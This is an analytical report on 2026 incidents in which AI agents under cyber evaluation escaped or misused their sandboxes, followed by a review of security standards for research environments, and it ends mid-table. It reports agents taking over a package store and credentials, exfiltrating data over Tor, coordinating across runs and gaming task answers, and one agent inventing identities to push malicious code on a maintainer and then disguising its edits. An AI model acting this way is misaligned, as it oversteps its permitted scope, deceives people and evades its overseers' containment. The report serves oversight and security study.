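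Irregular also argues that its logs are hard to monitor. Models in these tests are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. This makes it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But when a test is meant to be offline, any connection to an outside address is a sign that something has gone wrong, whatever the model is doing with it.

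Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it is expanding its manual review of what models do. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Anthropic, one of Irregular's customers, now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* includes this in a wider set of changes. OpenAI, another customer, promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test.

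### The UK government's tester

AISI had deliberately switched on the internet connection to make its tests realistic and to let agents download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), internet access was standard in its cyber testing, as was removing the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Of these runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. They worked inside virtual machines, which kept them separate from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. It did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

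In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of these were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

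Agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub login token that an agent running another developer's model had left in public view. OpenAI's agents had affected one another's runs in a similar way through an internal package store. At AISI, the agents did so through a public website, so separate virtual machines could not keep the runs independent as long as all of them could write to the internet.

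On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. But the activity had begun three days before the alert, and AISI caught it through general network monitoring because it had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and its account was public by 4 August.

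AISI accepts much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. These prompts resemble the impossible tasks that pushed OpenAI's agents towards the limits of their sandbox, but they can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI was unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

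The institute said it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had for its other evaluations, and that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It was also introducing monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions during a run, adding checks that tasks could be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained. In a further post on 23 October, it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the open-source project.

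### Three kinds of failure

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating a model's escape from a sandbox as the same problem as its misbehaviour outside a test's scope. The cases at Irregular show a third possibility between the two, in which everyone wrongly believes a boundary exists.

A boundary is *broken* when a model defeats a control that is in place, as in OpenAI's July incident, where agents exploited flaws in a package store that should have refused their requests. A boundary is *unconfigured* when the operator intends a control but never puts it in place, as in all the Irregular cases. OpenAI's escape of 20 September appears to be another example, since reports attribute it to a configuration error. Access is *misused* when the operator deliberately opens a connection and the model uses it for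 something the operator had not allowed, as at AISI.

Some of these failures reflect worse on the operator than others. A broken boundary doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because the flaw may have been unknown. An unconfigured boundary is harder to excuse because it is easy to test for. When a model misuses access it was given, a test of the boundary would have found nothing wrong. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and the mistake was allowing open internet access without rules for its use or anyone watching.

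In another OpenAI case, one of the company's agents opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it in September. The delay of about three months is comparable to those at Anthropic and Google, but these facts alone are not enough to determine whether a boundary failed, was missing or had been opened on purpose.

| Case and operator of the environment | Intended boundary | What was missing | Who was affected | Who noticed, and when the public learned | Kind of failure |
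|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July incident, in its own environment | No direct internet access | An independent control behind the package store | Hugging Face and others | Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Broken boundary |
| Anthropic's four incidents, at Irregular | No internet access | A closed connection, and a check that it was closed | Several outside organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts; about three months after the earliest of the first three, eight after the January case | Unconfigured boundary |
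| OpenAI's separate case, at Irregular | No internet access | A closed connection | The owner of a real website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July; public on 4 August | Unconfigured boundary |
| Meta's case, at Irregular | No internet access | A closed connection | One company | Irregular told affected developers in late July; public in early August | Unconfigured boundary |
| Google's three breaches, at Irregular | No internet access | A closed connection | Three companies | Irregular, which told Google in late July; public on 18 September, four months after the breaches | Unconfigured boundary |
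| AISI's incident, in its own environment | Attacks only inside the simulated networks | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring of the test | Open-source maintainers and users of GitHub | AISI, three days after the activity began; public about a week later | Misused access |

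## Why might weak isolation concern the public and not only the company?

A company with poorly protected test systems usually risks its own data and money, and governments mostly leave the company to fix the problem. Weak isolation becomes a public concern if a failure harms other people, or if they rely on test results that a failure can spoil.

### The case for oversight

A developer gains from loose isolation because tests start sooner and agents can do more, but if a model gets out, others bear part of the harm. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, called this "a classic externality". The developer will therefore tend to spend less on isolation than it would if it had to pay for all the damage. Ward (2026) also objects, in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, that the tests reached companies that had never consented to them.

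Any company with a server puts others at some risk, because criminals can take over the server and attack from it. A cyber evaluation is riskier because the developer has deliberately instructed a model to carry out attacks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AI developers with chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she points out that these industries face oversight of their internal operations as well as their products. The comparison is apt in that the danger arises before anything goes on sale, though it is less apt for the scale of the harm so far.

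Outsiders also can't see whether a developer's controls are any good. On 1 July 2026, an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, explained in a public talk why microVMs were the best design for agent sandboxes, as The Stack reported. OpenAI didn't require microVMs for all its research sandboxes until 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Bhardwaj may have described his own system accurately, but his audience couldn't tell where else the company used microVMs and could reasonably have concluded that its research agents ran in them.

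Publishing more documents would only partly help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies have good reasons to keep many security details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise. A company also chooses how to describe its own failure. Kate Klonick, writing in Lawfare, thinks "we need regulation" is the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face incident and finds OpenAI's account of it more revealing. She notes that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. The company's technical report five weeks later did reveal configuration mistakes.

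The argument from competition is that isolation takes time, rivals who skip it can release sooner, and customers can't tell the difference. The Stack blames a "rush to vet an unreleased model" for the July failure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Neither claim proves much about competition, since a company without rivals could also have restarted its tests too early. OpenAI's two pauses show that it would accept delays, though only after public failures. There is better evidence in the debate over disconnecting data centres, where former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubted that the burden would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. If a precaution is worthwhile only when competitors take it too, someone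 has to require it of all of them.

Developers depend on many of the same outside testers and much of the same software. In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) criticises the industry's reliance on a small pool of evaluators. According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, one of these evaluators, Irregular, was behind incidents at four developers, which took seven weeks to become public. Each customer could see only its own tests, so none could easily notice the pattern. Software such as the Linux kernel poses a similar problem, because one flaw can weaken several developers' sandboxes at once. But concentration also makes oversight easier, since a single check of Irregular's network connections might have protected all four customers.

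Finally, a compromised environment can make test results unreliable. An evaluation is meant to measure what one model can do by itself under known conditions. In July, OpenAI's agents traded information across runs and found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. Scores earned this way could overstate a model's skill, and falsified records could make the model look better behaved than it is.

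Weak isolation concerns governments because they use the results of safety tests. Toner writes that the White House has begun, in effect, to require these tests before companies release their most advanced models. Officials who rely on a test need to know that the environment stayed isolated while it ran. A compromised test could lead to a wrong release decision, though no such case has been documented so far.

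### Is this just ordinary security engineering?

Many security practitioners think the incidents have been overblown. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, described a "collective eye roll" among them in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). He said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. A prototype agent running on his co-founder's home network found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out of that network, and it began scanning other systems.

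Another security executive, Aviv Nahum, called the 2026 incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Standard remedies include giving a program only the access it needs and dividing a network into separate parts. Startups have begun selling products to secure AI sandboxes. If engineers know what to do and can buy the tools, it isn't obvious why AI developers need special oversight.

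A problem can be ordinary for engineers and still concern the public. Lifts are ordinary engineering, and governments have them inspected because passengers can't examine the cables. The practitioners are largely right that the remedies for weak isolation are familiar, although OpenAI's agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about. Familiar remedies make inspection easier because inspectors know what to look for. Knowing the remedies was evidently not enough for several of the world's best-funded AI developers, which relied on tests that nobody had confirmed were cut off from the internet.

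A related objection is that little harm resulted. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, supports tougher liability but calls the data compromise reported by late July "fairly benign". *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny*, a sceptical article in the newsletter The Dossier, attributes the alarm to a repeated error by one contractor, Irregular. It cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, who called the coverage "marketing theatre". All five incidents in the article involved Irregular, but it omits the attack on Hugging Face and the incident at AISI, neither of which Irregular caused.

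In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that the damage was limited and that money could compensate for it. But he argues that once OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals and containment had failed, the only remaining limit on the damage was the agents' narrow goal, which was connected with a test. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more damage. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that worse outcome is, and the incidents so far give little basis for an estimate.

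### Do reputation and liability already do the job?

Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His view deserves some weight because his company was the victim. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) also sees promise in holding companies responsible, except where an agent has no owner. Developers have commercial reasons to be careful too. Bhardwaj said in his July talk that a company that loses trust once finds it very hard to regain.

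These incentives are real. After July, OpenAI halted valuable training runs and spent heavily on attacking its own defences. But it did so after the damage, and an incentive can prevent harm only if it leads a company to act beforehand.

A developer faces liability or reputational damage for a model's escape only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the company. Hugging Face's own investigation did not identify the model behind the attack, and two organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions.

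Weil sees further difficulties in court. A victim would have to establish what reasonable care means for an experimental technology, while the developer holds most of the evidence. A catastrophic accident could also cost more than the company is worth, in which case the threat of having to pay would not deter it. He recommends strict liability, under which a developer would pay however careful it had been, together with compulsory insurance. He likes that strict liability leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to reduce risk.

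His proposal is a serious alternative to inspection, and the externality argument supports both about equally. But strict liability wouldn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue, or an official who needs to trust a test result. An insurer would also need to assess the risk, so it might require an audit anyway.

### Realism against containment

AISI's wish for realistic tests was reasonable. Developers who test a model without internet access may underestimate what it could do in an attacker's hands, and the public may then face a greater danger after release. The Mint editorial *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* makes the general point that capable systems need freedom to find new solutions, and that more freedom makes their behaviour harder to predict.

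How much realism a tester must give up depends on what the agent needs from outside. If it needs only software, the tester gives up little. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that sandboxed agents did not need access to a package store with an outside connection. They could ask a person or another agent for a package and collect it from a location they could read but not write to. This is slower, but the agent gets the same software. Keirstead added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

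Web pages are harder to simulate. Agents can practise searching and reading on OpenAI's stored pages, but the pages go out of date, and agents can't use them to open an account or wait for a reply.

Other people are the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. At AISI, an agent used invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Using actors or simulated maintainers would have revealed less about whether the trick works on someone who isn't expecting it. But the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and researchers who study deception in people normally need an ethics board's permission.

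Another drawback of simulation is that models may detect it. Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they had concluded that everything around them was fake. A model that learns to expect simulations may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, or may still expect a simulation when doing real work. However, Anthropic's reruns of old transcripts suggest that researchers can investigate some questions about real-world behaviour without giving a model access to the real world.

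Most tests don't need open internet access. A tester can supply software and stored pages, and allow connections to a few named addresses when the question requires it. Some tests will still need open access to give a convincing answer. The public has the strongest interest in the decision to run these tests, because they put outsiders at risk to gain knowledge for the tester. AISI now asks its staff to justify internet access each time, but the people who judge the justification also work at AISI.

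### Would scrutiny make developers say less?

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from the developers, which had no general duty to publish so much. Publishing these details can make a developer easier to sue. Weil observes that OpenAI's blog post removed practical obstacles that a plaintiff would normally face, because it identified the company and documented its decision to weaken safeguards. Other developers may respond by publishing less or investigating less thoroughly. A detailed audit report could also help thieves and hostile governments, since it would list the weak points of systems that hold very valuable models.

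Brundage and colleagues answer the point about secrets by noting that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement and publish only a summary. Each additional person with access could still leak secrets, but these safeguards make the risk similar to one that companies already accept when it suits them.

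The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, but voluntary disclosure isn't working very well either. Google disclosed its model's three breaches only when a newspaper asked about them, four months after they happened. A disclosure rule for every developer would at least keep the most open company from looking the most dangerous. Lawmakers could also protect companies that report honestly from some penalties, although too much protection would weaken liability.

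Outside oversight also depends on whether the people doing the checking are competent and independent. In discussing the White House's policy on model releases, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complains that officials lack technical staff and that nobody knows which standards a company has to meet. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* cites David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, on private auditors' conflicts of interest, and adds that an auditor sees only what the company allows. These problems are reasons to design oversight carefully. They are reasons to have no oversight only if bad oversight would be worse than none, which can happen when people relax because of a meaningless certificate.

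### Three claims that people run together

Critics who say developers shouldn't train dangerous models "in the cloud" may be objecting to rented computers, weak isolation, or the lack of independent checks on that isolation. The incidents support some of these objections much more than others.

The developers' accounts give little support to the claim that cloud hosting is the problem. They don't describe a model breaking through the barrier that a cloud provider maintains between its customers. When OpenAI's agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, they did not breach the platform's isolation, according to Modal. The failures were mostly in things the customer or tester controlled, such as credentials, package stores and network rules. If OpenAI had owned the building and connected the same package store to the internet, its agents could have left by the same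 route. A large cloud provider can also employ more security specialists than most of its customers can, and can repair the virtualisation software for all of them at once.

Cloud hosting changes what can go wrong, because anyone who obtains control-plane credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, may be able to alter the network boundary. Even a good provider doesn't protect a customer that guards its own administrator accounts poorly.

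There is much stronger evidence that limited isolation is a problem. In July, agents got out through a shared service with no independent control behind it. The tests at Irregular relied on a single boundary, which was missing. AISI's case fits less well, because better isolation would have helped only if the institute had first decided to restrict internet access.

The evidence for outside checks is mixed. Internal checks missed open connections for months, and OpenAI's staff saw warnings but didn't act on them. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems are direct evidence that outsiders can find things insiders have missed. But OpenAI's own red-teaming also found serious weaknesses once the company put enough effort into it. And Irregular and AISI were outside testers, but their independence from the developers didn't make their environments secure.

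The incidents show that nobody was checking these environments properly, but they aren't enough to show that the checker has to come from outside. That conclusion also depends on two other points. A developer's internal team works for the company that wants to release the model, and the public can't see whether the team did its job.

### When the concern is strong and when it is weak

Most research workloads don't need a government's attention. For example, a small model that sorts photographs on an isolated machine is very unlikely to attack anyone. Five conditions help to identify the workloads that do need attention.

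| Condition | Weaker concern | Stronger concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | The model fails at most hacking tasks | The model can find unknown flaws in the software that confines it |
| Safeguards | Filters and safety training match the public product | The tester has removed filters, or safety training is unfinished |
| Reachable services | None, or read-only copies made for one run | A shared store, login or logging service with an outside connection |
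| Parallel runs | A few runs that cannot affect one another | Thousands of runs with a common place to leave files |
| Ability to stop | A tested automatic stop that works within minutes | A person has to notice, investigate and decide |

An agent's capability matters most when there is a real barrier to break. A much weaker agent can get through where there is no barrier, as Antani's prototype did in 2019. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren't flukes, they're patterns*, notes that one model breached a company even though its cyber-risk rating was no higher than moderate. A low rating is therefore a poor reason to skip checking the network.

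In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls the incident a kind of upper bound, because the product's protections were off and might have prevented it. But he also expects those protections to be permeable and more incidents to follow. Even if the protections are permeable, a test without them needs stronger isolation than ordinary use of the same model.

An event that is rare in a single run can become likely over many runs. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider, roughly the upper limit that Irregular gave for its advanced simulations. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 runs and 63% for 10,000. The formula does not hold if the runs can share information, because one agent's discovery can raise the chance of escape for all the others.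 In July, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that a few had made possible.

To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to test it at full strength with at least some safeguards off. The developer can still cut off the model's access to services, separate the runs and make them easy to stop. These three conditions are the most useful for oversight because the operator controls them and someone else can check them.

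The conditions can also change while a test is running. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a judgment made at the start of the test. He recommends deciding again whether to continue each time an agent acquires a new capability. By that standard, OpenAI should have reconsidered its ExploitGym runs no later than when an agent became an administrator of the package store.

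## Do cloud-hosted sandboxes meet a recognised security standard?

Anyone who inspects a research environment needs a standard to compare it with. Several existing standards cover parts of a cloud-hosted sandbox, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates under some of them. But the certificates cover the products these companies sell, and the standards were mostly written without considering a program that would attack its own sandbox.

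### Who secures what in a rented cloud

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement known as shared responsibility. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a typical division. AWS looks after its buildings, its physical servers and the virtualisation software that keeps customers' machines apart. A customer that rents a basic virtual machine has to update the operating system, configure the firewall and maintain any software it installs. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud.

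How security work is divided between the cloud provider and the customer depends on the service. AWS runs the operating system behind its storage service, for example, so customers mainly have to manage their data and decide who can access it. The cluster that OpenAI's agents took over on 19 July used a managed Kubernetes service, where the provider does more than for a basic virtual machine but less than for storage. A developer using such a service needs to know exactly who updates the host machines, because each side can easily assume the other does.

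Under a division like this, the developer is responsible for most of a research sandbox. The developer chooses the design, issues the credentials, runs the package store and writes the network rules. The provider mainly supplies the barrier between one customer's machines and another's.

An auditor's report on a cloud provider covers the provider's own controls. It usually also lists "complementary user entity controls", which are tasks the customer must carry out. TrustNet, a compliance company, advises buyers to read this list because it shifts responsibility to them. According to Journal of Accountancy, a report on any supplier helps a customer assess risk but doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility for it.

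According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a company may exclude its suppliers' controls from its audit report, using what auditors call the carve-out method. A developer could therefore leave out its cloud provider's controls. A reader could then have clean reports on both companies even though no auditor had examined how the developer's settings and the provider's platform worked together.

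### How agents took over a container on an intact platform

Modal, the cloud service that OpenAI's agents used during the attack on Hugging Face, runs each customer's code in containers that it isolates with gVisor or microVMs. One customer used Modal to host an application for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that this customer had "published an unauthenticated endpoint". Anyone on the internet could use this endpoint to run code in the customer's sandboxes without logging in.

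Agents had full control inside the customer's container by 9 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers two days later. According to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, Hugging Face called the container a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". On 12 July, agents used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network, which let them reach code that Hugging Face had shielded from the open internet.

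Bubna says that nobody compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The claim comes from the company with the most to lose if it is false, but OpenAI repeats it and it fits what the agents did. They were trying to get a machine with an open internet connection, and controlling the container gave them one, so they had little reason to break out of it.

The agents were uninvited users of a container run by Modal's customer. Modal's isolation protected Modal and its other customers from whatever happened inside that container. It couldn't protect the customer from anyone the customer had let in, or protect Hugging Face from activity coming from the container. A platform's isolation can therefore hold even when an attacker takes over a sandbox on it.

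Modal publishes a list of which security tasks fall to it and which fall to its customers. Customers decide which addresses to expose and how users log in. For untrusted code, including code written by language models, Modal supplies the isolation, and the customer has to limit outbound traffic and keep credentials out of the code's reach. This wording dates from late 2026 and Modal may have changed it after the July incident, but a section on shared responsibility already existed in June. Modal had also completed an independent security audit by January 2025, according to its own announcement (Modal, 2025). The incident does not contradict that audit, which could not have shown that one customer had left a sandbox open.

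Providers write these divisions of responsibility themselves, and the party that has to act isn't always the one that could most easily prevent a mistake. Modal now lets customers block all unauthenticated addresses in their workspaces. If platforms turned on such a block by default, customers would have to deliberately choose to open a sandbox to strangers.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors check

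Modal's audit was a SOC 2 examination, which the AICPA, a professional body for US accountants, designed for companies that provide services to other organisations. The company's managers describe the system and its controls, and state in writing that the controls are suitable. An independent auditor then gives an opinion on that description. The auditor uses criteria from the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

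A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one point in time. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a longer period. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that the auditor does this by examining a sample of days. If a company requires staff to review every security alert, a Type 1 auditor would check that the rule exists and makes sense, while a Type 2 auditor would also look at what staff did with the alerts on the sampled days. The difference matters a great deal for a sandbox. OpenAI designed its research environment to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic, and an opinion on that design in spring 2026 might well have been favourable.

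Even a Type 2 auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets its own service commitments and system requirements, not whether the system has a fixed list of protections. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the AICPA's document doesn't define the controls. One company could probably pass with ordinary containers and another with microVMs, as long as each met its own commitments and requirements.

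SOC 2 is an awkward fit for a research environment because the environment serves no customers. A developer may have made no service commitments about it, and certainly none to the outsiders an escaped agent might attack. Another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, suits the purpose better. According to the Department of Labor document, any organisation can commission one. It normally covers the organisation's whole security programme, and managers have to answer for every control, even those a supplier operates. The public can read the report, whereas only people with enough knowledge of the system, such as customers and informed regulators, may use a SOC 2 report. The auditor would still judge the developer against objectives the developer had chosen, so those objectives would have to include containment.

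ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls from the standard it uses and why. An outside certification body then audits this management system and returns regularly. A certificate shows that the company manages security systematically within a stated scope. The auditors may examine network rules and patching records, but they don't normally attack the system to test its defences.

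The developers' certificates aren't useful here because of their scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which the company updated a week after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, lists the products its auditors cover. The list includes business versions of ChatGPT, the programming interface that customers use, and a coding assistant, but not the research environment. Anthropic likewise presents its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates in connection with its commercial products. One of the certificates is for ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems.

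According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. In the last eight weeks of that period, OpenAI's agents built a message board, reached the internet and took over the package store. An auditor could have given a clean opinion on ChatGPT Enterprise for the same twelve months without examining these events. That opinion would have been correct, since OpenAI says the incident affected no customer data or products.

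### NIST's container guide and its unfinished work on AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance that many companies use voluntarily. Its 2017 guide to containers addresses the weaknesses of a sandbox much more directly than a general management standard does. The guide's countermeasures cover the hardware, the host's operating system, the software that runs containers, the files from which containers start, the registry that stores those files, and the orchestrator that schedules the work.

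Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* reproduces NIST's list of risks, which includes a shared kernel, unlimited network access from containers, flaws in the host's software and excessive user rights. OpenAI's July incident involved several of these, nine years after NIST listed them. TechBeacon reports that NIST's guide also emphasises prompt updates and recommends storing nothing unique on the host, so that an operator can replace a machine without losing data.

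Modal cites the same guide when explaining to customers why ordinary containers may not be enough for untrusted code. It says gVisor's substitute kernel can make only about 68 kinds of request to the host's kernel. Such a number is useful to an inspector because it indicates how much of the host remains exposed, and an engineer can check it.

Unlike SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the container guide is advice, and a company can't get a certificate for following it. An auditor can still assess a company against it if the company agrees. Its main limitation is that it deals with containers one system at a time. An operator could follow its advice on hosts, registries and containers fairly closely and still overlook a chain of services that leads out of the sandbox.

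NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through what it calls overlays. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system and adds instructions for applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

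The work has moved more slowly than model development. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI in early 2026. In January, NIST (2025) described the mapping of controls for AI developers as "resources pending". Mondaq reported that the agency was also asking the public how to secure agents. Sandbox requirements would fit naturally in the overlay for developers, because the catalogue already contains controls for network boundaries and NIST could specify how strictly to apply them to an agent under test.

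### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has gone further towards telling auditors what to look for at an AI developer. It released its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) on 22 June, four days before OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package store. Auditors who follow the guidelines confirm that an independent assessment takes place at least once a year and covers training environments. They also check whether independent auditors verified that earlier faults were fixed. A developer that followed these two rules would be more open to scrutiny than one whose certificates cover only its products.

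Other parts of the guidelines are also relevant to a sandbox. Auditors review how the developer stores and replaces credentials, sample its repair records to see whether it fixed flaws on time, and look at the files that define its network rules. They also check whether the developer can detect unauthorised changes to its settings. The guidelines provide for extra audits after significant changes, which would suit a research environment whose models improve every few months.

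The "Agents Security Boundaries" control has a less helpful starting point. The auditor first determines whether the model can act as an agent, then examines the model's own guardrails, such as refusals and output filters, as the first line of the boundary. This makes sense for a model in a product, but in a cyber evaluation the tester may have deliberately turned some of these guardrails off. An auditor who concentrated on them could then be examining safeguards that are not in use.

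### RAND's five levels and the theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known security scale written for frontier developers. It defines five levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing a model.

| Level | Attacker that the developer should be able to stop | Rough budget of such an attack |
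|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker who tries many targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organisation in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in an operation of the highest priority | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Since 2025, the SL5 Task Force has been working out what that level would require in practice. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its 2025 safety framework to say how well it should protect the weights of models with particular dangerous abilities.

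The scale measures how hard it is to steal a model's weights, so a developer can score well while containing its agents badly. The developer could keep the weights on a few closely guarded machines and run the agents' sandboxes elsewhere, with a loosely controlled route to the internet. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit hinders the theft of a very large file but not the short requests that an agent needs for a break-in.

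RAND's budgets also reflect the people, time and equipment an outsider would need to get in, whereas an agent is already inside and the developer pays for its computing power. The insider at level 3 is the closest match to an agent on the scale, but an employee has something to lose, usually works alone, and can't try thousands of approaches at once. A developer prepared for a disloyal engineer would have some of the right controls, such as narrow permissions and good logs, but would probably underestimate how many attempts an agent could make and how quickly.

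Containment and weight protection overlap at the highest security levels. A developer that cut its whole research cluster off from outside networks to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights would also make it much harder for an agent to escape. Securing the control plane also serves both aims, because whoever controls it may be able to reach the weights and open the network. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage, removed the other copies and began replacing the encryption keys.

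Inspectors could use RAND's scale fairly by asking for two separate ratings, one for how well the developer protects its weights from theft and one for how well it confines its strongest model. Nobody has yet defined levels for confinement that are as widely known as RAND's.

### What developers promise about research environments

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Their security sections have traditionally focused on theft of model weights. OpenAI's most detailed public commitments on confinement are instead in the plan of action at the end of its August 2026 technical report.

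OpenAI says technical controls will block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems. These workloads may use only a service that holds stored copies of web pages. Other research workloads may fetch live pages case by case. The company is also placing sensors on host machines, setting tripwires for intruders, and developing tools that use its own models to test regularly whether the boundaries hold.

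An outsider could check some of these promises, such as whether a sandbox runs inside a virtual machine and whether it can reach an outside address. It would be harder to check whether OpenAI applies the controls to the right workloads, since OpenAI decides which ones count as high-risk. The plan sets no completion dates, isn't tied to any outside standard and provides for review only by OpenAI's own safety bodies.

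OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. This may be the most useful promise for an auditor, who can check a decision against a written rule much more easily than against an employee's general judgment.

### Would a routine audit have found the weaknesses?

Six weaknesses from OpenAI's account make a good test of the existing standards. The table assumes that OpenAI had included its research environment in an ordinary yearly audit before July, although it apparently had not. The last column is inference from how such audits work, since no auditor has published an examination of that environment.

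| Weakness | Where existing standards address it | Would a routine audit probably have found it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
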